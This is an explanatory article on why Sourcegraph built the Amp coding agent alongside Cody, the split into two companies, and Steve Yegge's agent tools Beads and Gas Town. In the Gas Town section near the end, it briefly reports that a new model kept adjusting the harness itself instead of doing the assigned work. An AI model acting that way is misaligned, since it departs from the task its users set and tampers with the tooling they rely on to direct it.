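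Models and prices have changed since these 2024 results, though the windows of mainstream models have grown less. *Your Codebase Has Its Own Language*, an undated blog post from a software vendor, lists a million tokens for Claude and two million for Gemini, with some specialized models reaching 100 million. Yegge estimated in 2023 that a million-line codebase comes to about 10 million tokens, so the Claude and Gemini windows would hold about 10% and 20% of it. The largest window in his essay would have held well under 1%. *GrepRAG*, a January 2026 study of code completion, still treats giving a model an entire repository as infeasible.

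## Why Sourcegraph moved to Amp, and what Yegge said about it

For two years, Cody's engineers had chosen which code to give the model before it wrote anything. In February 2025, Quinn Slack, Sourcegraph's chief executive, and Thorsten Ball, an engineer who had just rejoined the company, tried letting the model choose. They gave it tools for working on a programmer's files and almost no restrictions. Ball writes in *Joy and Curiosity 65* that the experiment became Amp, which Sourcegraph released that May.

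### One bug in Cody and in Amp

Suppose a company's software logs people out after one minute instead of one hour if they signed in through SAML. The settings file, `defaults.yaml`, has the line `ttl: 60`, with a comment giving the unit as minutes. But `saml_handler.go` passes the number to a function in `session.go` that treats it as seconds.

When a programmer asks Cody about the bug, Cody searches the codebase and then calls the model to write an answer. The search should find both `.go` files but may well miss the settings file, which mentions neither SAML nor logins. The retrieved code would then show that a session lasts `ttl` seconds but not the value of `ttl`, so the model could at most suggest checking it. The programmer opens the settings file, pastes the line into the chat, copies the corrected code into the editor, runs the tests and pastes back any errors.

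In Amp, the model does most of this. Ball explained the design in Latent Space's *Amp* (2025), a September podcast interview with him and Slack. He defined an agent as a model, a system prompt (its standing instructions), tools, and the prompts that go with those tools, along with broad permission to use them. Programmers call the software that supplies all this a harness. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next. With invented details, a run might go like this:

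| Step | What the model asks for | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for "saml" | `saml_handler.go` handles these logins |
| 2 | read `saml_handler.go` | it calls `newSession(user, ttl)` |
| 3 | read `session.go` | `newSession` counts in seconds |
| 4 | search for "ttl" | `defaults.yaml` sets it to 60 minutes |
| 5 | multiply by 60 in `session.go`, then run the tests | a test of password logins fails, because they already pass seconds |
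| 6 | undo that, multiply in `saml_handler.go` instead, then run the tests | every test passes |

In step 4, the model finds the settings file by searching for a word from the code it read in step 2. The programmer's question did not contain that word, so a search based on the question alone would probably have missed the file. The failed test in step 5 lets the model recover from a bad fix, so it can finish a long task without getting every step right. Without a test for password logins, Amp would have stopped there and left a new bug in the code.

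The loop is expensive because each call to the model includes everything so far. If the first call has 5,000 tokens and each result adds 3,000, ten calls use 185,000 tokens in total, while one question to Cody might use 10,000. Model providers often charge less for text that a model has just processed, but the difference in cost is still large.

### Why Slack and Ball started a new product

Summaries of the interview differ on which model impressed them. In Latent Space's *Building the God Coding Agent* (2025), Ball says he came back just as Claude 3.5 was released. In the fuller transcript, he starts to say 3.5 and then settles on 3.7. The dates support 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, whereas 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024.

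Slack thought people had needed eight or nine months to discover what 3.5 Sonnet could do. If he is right, a model good enough to run an agent was available in mid-2024, when Sourcegraph was still refining Cody's search. Part of the delay came from how few people had tried giving a model tools and letting it work, though a better model made that experiment more convincing.

Ball argued for a separate product mainly because of Cody's customers. The large ones had long contracts and expected a chat assistant. He didn't think Sourcegraph could tell them that a new mode cost much more and worked completely differently. He also thought a $20 subscription could not pay for an agent, and recalled that saying so at the time offended people. He did not blame Cody's existing machinery, which he said worked for Cody.

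He also wanted to release software faster. Cody was tied to the release schedule of Sourcegraph's main platform, which some customers ran on their own servers. Amp's team of about eight people released changes 15 times a day without formal code reviews, while other Sourcegraph teams handled security and servers. Ball kept the harness small so that he could throw away parts that a new model made unnecessary. He saw no point in spending three months on a separate model for applying edits if the next version of the main model could make the edits itself.

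Slack cared most about building the best coding agent. He said that no tool had kept developers' loyalty for more than 6 to 12 months, and that a new name freed the company from what people expected of Cody. Sourcegraph's profitable search business paid for the experiment. Sourcegraph also left out of Amp some features that large customers usually demand, including a choice of models. Cody had offered that choice on the premise that models were interchangeable, but Ball now thought a model worked best with prompts and tools tuned to it.

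Beyang Liu, the other founder, doubted in 2023 that an LLM could direct a search for code. By January 2026, agents were writing 90% of his code, according to *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), published by a16z, a Sourcegraph investor. His habits had changed a lot, but that doesn't explain why he backed Amp.

None of this tests Amp against Cody. Ball preferred using the product and talking to customers to collecting data, and Slack cited usage growth of more than 50% a month. Fast growth from a small base in a booming market is weak evidence that Amp's design was better. The worked example is a stronger reason to expect that it was, at least for bugs whose cause is several files away from the symptom.

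Sourcegraph closed Cody's Free and Pro plans on 23 July 2025 but kept the enterprise version. Two months later, the Latent Space host called Cody "a brand that has passed", which was true only for individual programmers.

### Yegge's case for agents

Yegge was still working on Cody when Slack and Ball began their experiment, and a competitor's agent, Claude Code, changed his mind. *12 posts tagged "steve-yegge"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his comment from 9 March 2025, after he had used Claude Code for a couple of days. He found it clunky, but it was getting through old bugs so quickly that it made other tools, "ours too", feel antiquated.

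Later that month he published *Revenge of the junior developer* on Sourcegraph's blog. He mainly argues that chat makes the programmer the bottleneck, because the programmer has to move text between the model and the code. An agent returns to the programmer only when it finishes, gets stuck or runs out of money. He estimates that this removes the programmer from 90% to 99% of the work.

Yegge's example is a request to fix a bug described in Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks. The agent looks for a way to read the ticket, and may write a throwaway program to fetch it. Then it searches the code, proposes a fix, writes tests and keeps working until they pass. This differs from how his 2023 essays described context. An index of the code would not contain the ticket, but the agent gets it without anyone having built a search for it in advance.

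Yegge said agents could so far handle only small and medium tasks, and that one told to fix every open ticket would get almost nowhere. They also stopped to ask permission before using each tool, which he called one of the biggest slowdowns.

Yegge put the cost of running an agent at $10 to $12 an hour, when many companies were paying about $30 a month per programmer for a coding assistant. He told companies to budget $80 to $100 a day, which covers eight to ten hours at $10. Five agents running at once would cost $50 an hour, or about $100,000 over a 2,000-hour working year.

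His estimates of the benefit are inconsistent. He writes that chat can be five times as productive as manual coding and agents five times as productive as chat, which would make agents 25 times as productive as manual coding. But he also values one agent at roughly one junior developer and expects a programmer with two of them to double their output. The second estimate is far more believable, but it is still well above the 30% gain in software releases that Demirer and colleagues later measured.

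Yegge credits Slack with most of the ideas in the essay, so it is not independent support for Slack's decision. The essay doesn't name Amp, although Yegge hints that new agents will soon appear in code editors. It also doesn't mention the data moat, and comes closest in a line near the end about connecting agents to companies' codebases, which Yegge calls "the next big game in town" and Sourcegraph's focus.

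In the essay, Yegge explained why agents would overtake chat, but not why Sourcegraph should build a separate product instead of adding an agent to Cody. Ball made the arguments about contracts and release schedules. Yegge's later comments on Amp were about what it was like to use. In Sourcegraph's *The brute squad*, he praised Amp's leaderboards, shared work and "friendly competition", and listed it with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as one of three serious commercial agents. On Changelog in 2025, he predicted the death of the integrated development environment (IDE), the kind of editor most programmers work in. He had been coding on a new computer for about ten days before he noticed that he hadn't installed one.

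### The split into two companies

On 2 December 2025, Sourcegraph announced that Amp would become a separate company. Slack left to run it, and Liu went with him. Dan Adler, who had joined Sourcegraph in 2016 and sold most of its first contracts, became Sourcegraph's chief executive.

Yegge's career page dates both the split and his departure to October. This is compatible with the later announcement. HackerNoon's *Sourcegraph spins out Amp to chase the AI coding frontier* reports that Slack wrote on LinkedIn that the businesses had already been operating more independently for 45 days, which means since 18 October. Yegge calls the split "a perfect moment" to leave and work independently. He doesn't say there whether he agreed with it, but he later described Sourcegraph as a great company, which suggests that he left on good terms.

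Slack and Adler explained in *Why Sourcegraph and Amp are becoming independent companies* that the two products had different customers and reached them in different ways. The announcement, as excerpted in Heavybit's *DevToolsDigest*, calls Sourcegraph "mission-critical" infrastructure, while Amp had to keep exploring what models could do. Amp's team thought they had to be ready to rebuild their product every few months, but a bank that depends on a search engine does not want its supplier to do that.

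*Amp, Inc*, the founding statement of the new company's 20 co-founders, describes the company as an independent research lab and says that Amp was profitable, but gives no figures. In September, Slack had claimed only positive gross margins, meaning that revenue exceeded direct costs such as model fees, before expenses like most salaries. He had also listed the benefits of staying inside Sourcegraph, including its revenue and its customers' trust. Within about a month, the two businesses were already separating. Ball wrote that the idea had gone from possible to inevitable over a few months.

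The same five investment firms took seats on both boards, so Sourcegraph's backers did not have to choose between the companies. The new company, Amp, Inc., later renamed itself Amp Frontier Corporation, and its product is still the coding agent.

Sourcegraph kept code search and the tools built on it, such as one for making the same change across many repositories. *The Code Comprehension Shift*, a March 2026 newsletter by rokosbas, credits the company with more than 800,000 developers and 54 billion lines of indexed code. Yegge's 2022 essay gave more than twice as many developers and about five times as many lines. The business probably did not shrink that much, and the two sources may be counting different things, but the gap is a good reason to be wary of both sources' figures.

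### Whether an agent needs an index

Adler had to explain why anyone would still buy a code index when agents could search for themselves. In *A note from Dan*, Adler (2025) argues that an agent still needs something to search with, and that no future model will be able to guess what it has not seen. He accepts that the older method, a single search before the model answers, had risen and fallen "so fast it became a meme".

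This is plainly true of the code itself, but it doesn't mean the agent needs an index, because an agent can make up for many of the weaknesses of plain text search. In the earlier example, a text search for `settle` missed the call to `closeOut` but found the import that renamed the function. A model that reads the import can search for `closeOut` next. This takes two searches instead of one lookup in a code graph, but nobody has to build or maintain the graph.

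The agent can do this only if it has access to `reports`. If the programmer has copied just `ledger` and `billing` to a laptop, the agent will never find the call. Adler's argument is strongest here, since some of Sourcegraph's customers have a million repositories. Even with access to all of them, an agent would be far too slow if it opened and read them one by one. The case for paying for an index is much weaker for a project that fits on one computer.

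Sourcegraph also argues that its Deep Search product saves space in a coding agent's context window. Deep Search is itself an agent that searches a company's code and returns an answer. A coding agent can call it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. If Deep Search reads 80,000 tokens of code and returns a 1,000-token answer, only the answer takes up space in the coding agent's context. But a coding agent can get much the same benefit by starting a second copy of itself to do the searching. In both cases, the summary may leave out a line of code that the coding agent needs.

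Adler supports his case with enthusiastic customer quotations but no measurements. A fair test would give the same agent and model the same tasks with the index on and then off, and compare how many it completed and what they cost. The test would have to include code spread over many repositories, where an index should help most.

In 2023 Yegge expected Sourcegraph's index to keep Cody ahead of its competitors. Adler now offers it to people who use Amp, Claude Code or Cursor. Sourcegraph can therefore earn money from the index whichever agent wins, but the index no longer gives any one agent an advantage the others can't buy.

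### Beads and the harness made for one project

Yegge recalls in *The Future of Coding Agents* (2026) that in August 2025, while still at Sourcegraph, he was running five to ten copies of Amp at once and began writing software to coordinate them. There he calls Amp a "luxury Rolls-Royce". Three days earlier, in *Welcome to Gas Town* (2026), he had listed it among Claude Code's "clones".

Running agents for days exposed a problem that code search doesn't solve. Each new session starts with an empty context. The agent can read the code again, but the code doesn't record what the last agent planned to do or which ideas had already failed. In October 2025 Yegge started Beads, which he introduced as a memory system for coding agents, according to his page for *Beads Blows Up*. Agents use it to track their own tasks, which are linked in a graph.

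In the SAML example, the agent might notice that `ttl` is a confusing name and record a task to change it. A new session the next day could find that task and carry on. This is still retrieval, and it supports Yegge's old view that a model depends on the context someone gives it. But here the agents write the useful record as they work, and an index of existing code could not supply it.

Yegge designed the commands in Beads by watching what agents tried to type and then making those attempts work. By January 2026 Beads had more than 100 subcommands, too many for most people to remember but apparently manageable for agents.

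Gas Town, launched on 1 January 2026, used Beads to coordinate large numbers of agents. Yegge meant other people to use it too. That August, in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2026), he wrote that he had only used Gas Town to build itself, and that it had broken down when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 because the new model kept trying to adjust Gas Town instead of starting on real work. His career page, however, calls Gas Town "a highly successful experiment".

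He replaced it with Wheelhouse, a private harness for developing Wyvern, his online game. From this he concluded that every harness will soon be "bespoke" and that companies trying to sell general ones will go broke. If he is right, Amp's business is at risk, because it mostly sells a general harness.

His evidence is thin. One harness failed, and its replacement works for one programmer on a game he has known for 30 years. The failure can also support the opposite conclusion. If a new model can break a harness overnight, someone has to repair it, and a vendor can do that once for all its customers. Ball's team had organized itself around this kind of change. Most companies would probably rather pay for those repairs than make them, unless agents get so good at building harnesses that the work costs almost nothing.

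Yegge also earns money teaching companies his techniques, so he benefits if they decide to build their own. He still recommends Beads to everyone, so he expects some parts to be reusable.

In *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories*, a November 2026 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Yegge argued that the future lies in swarms of small models instead of ever-larger ones. Three months earlier, he had written that Opus could not understand the code of his game Wyvern and that he had been waiting for a smarter model, Claude Fable 5, before returning to the game full-time.
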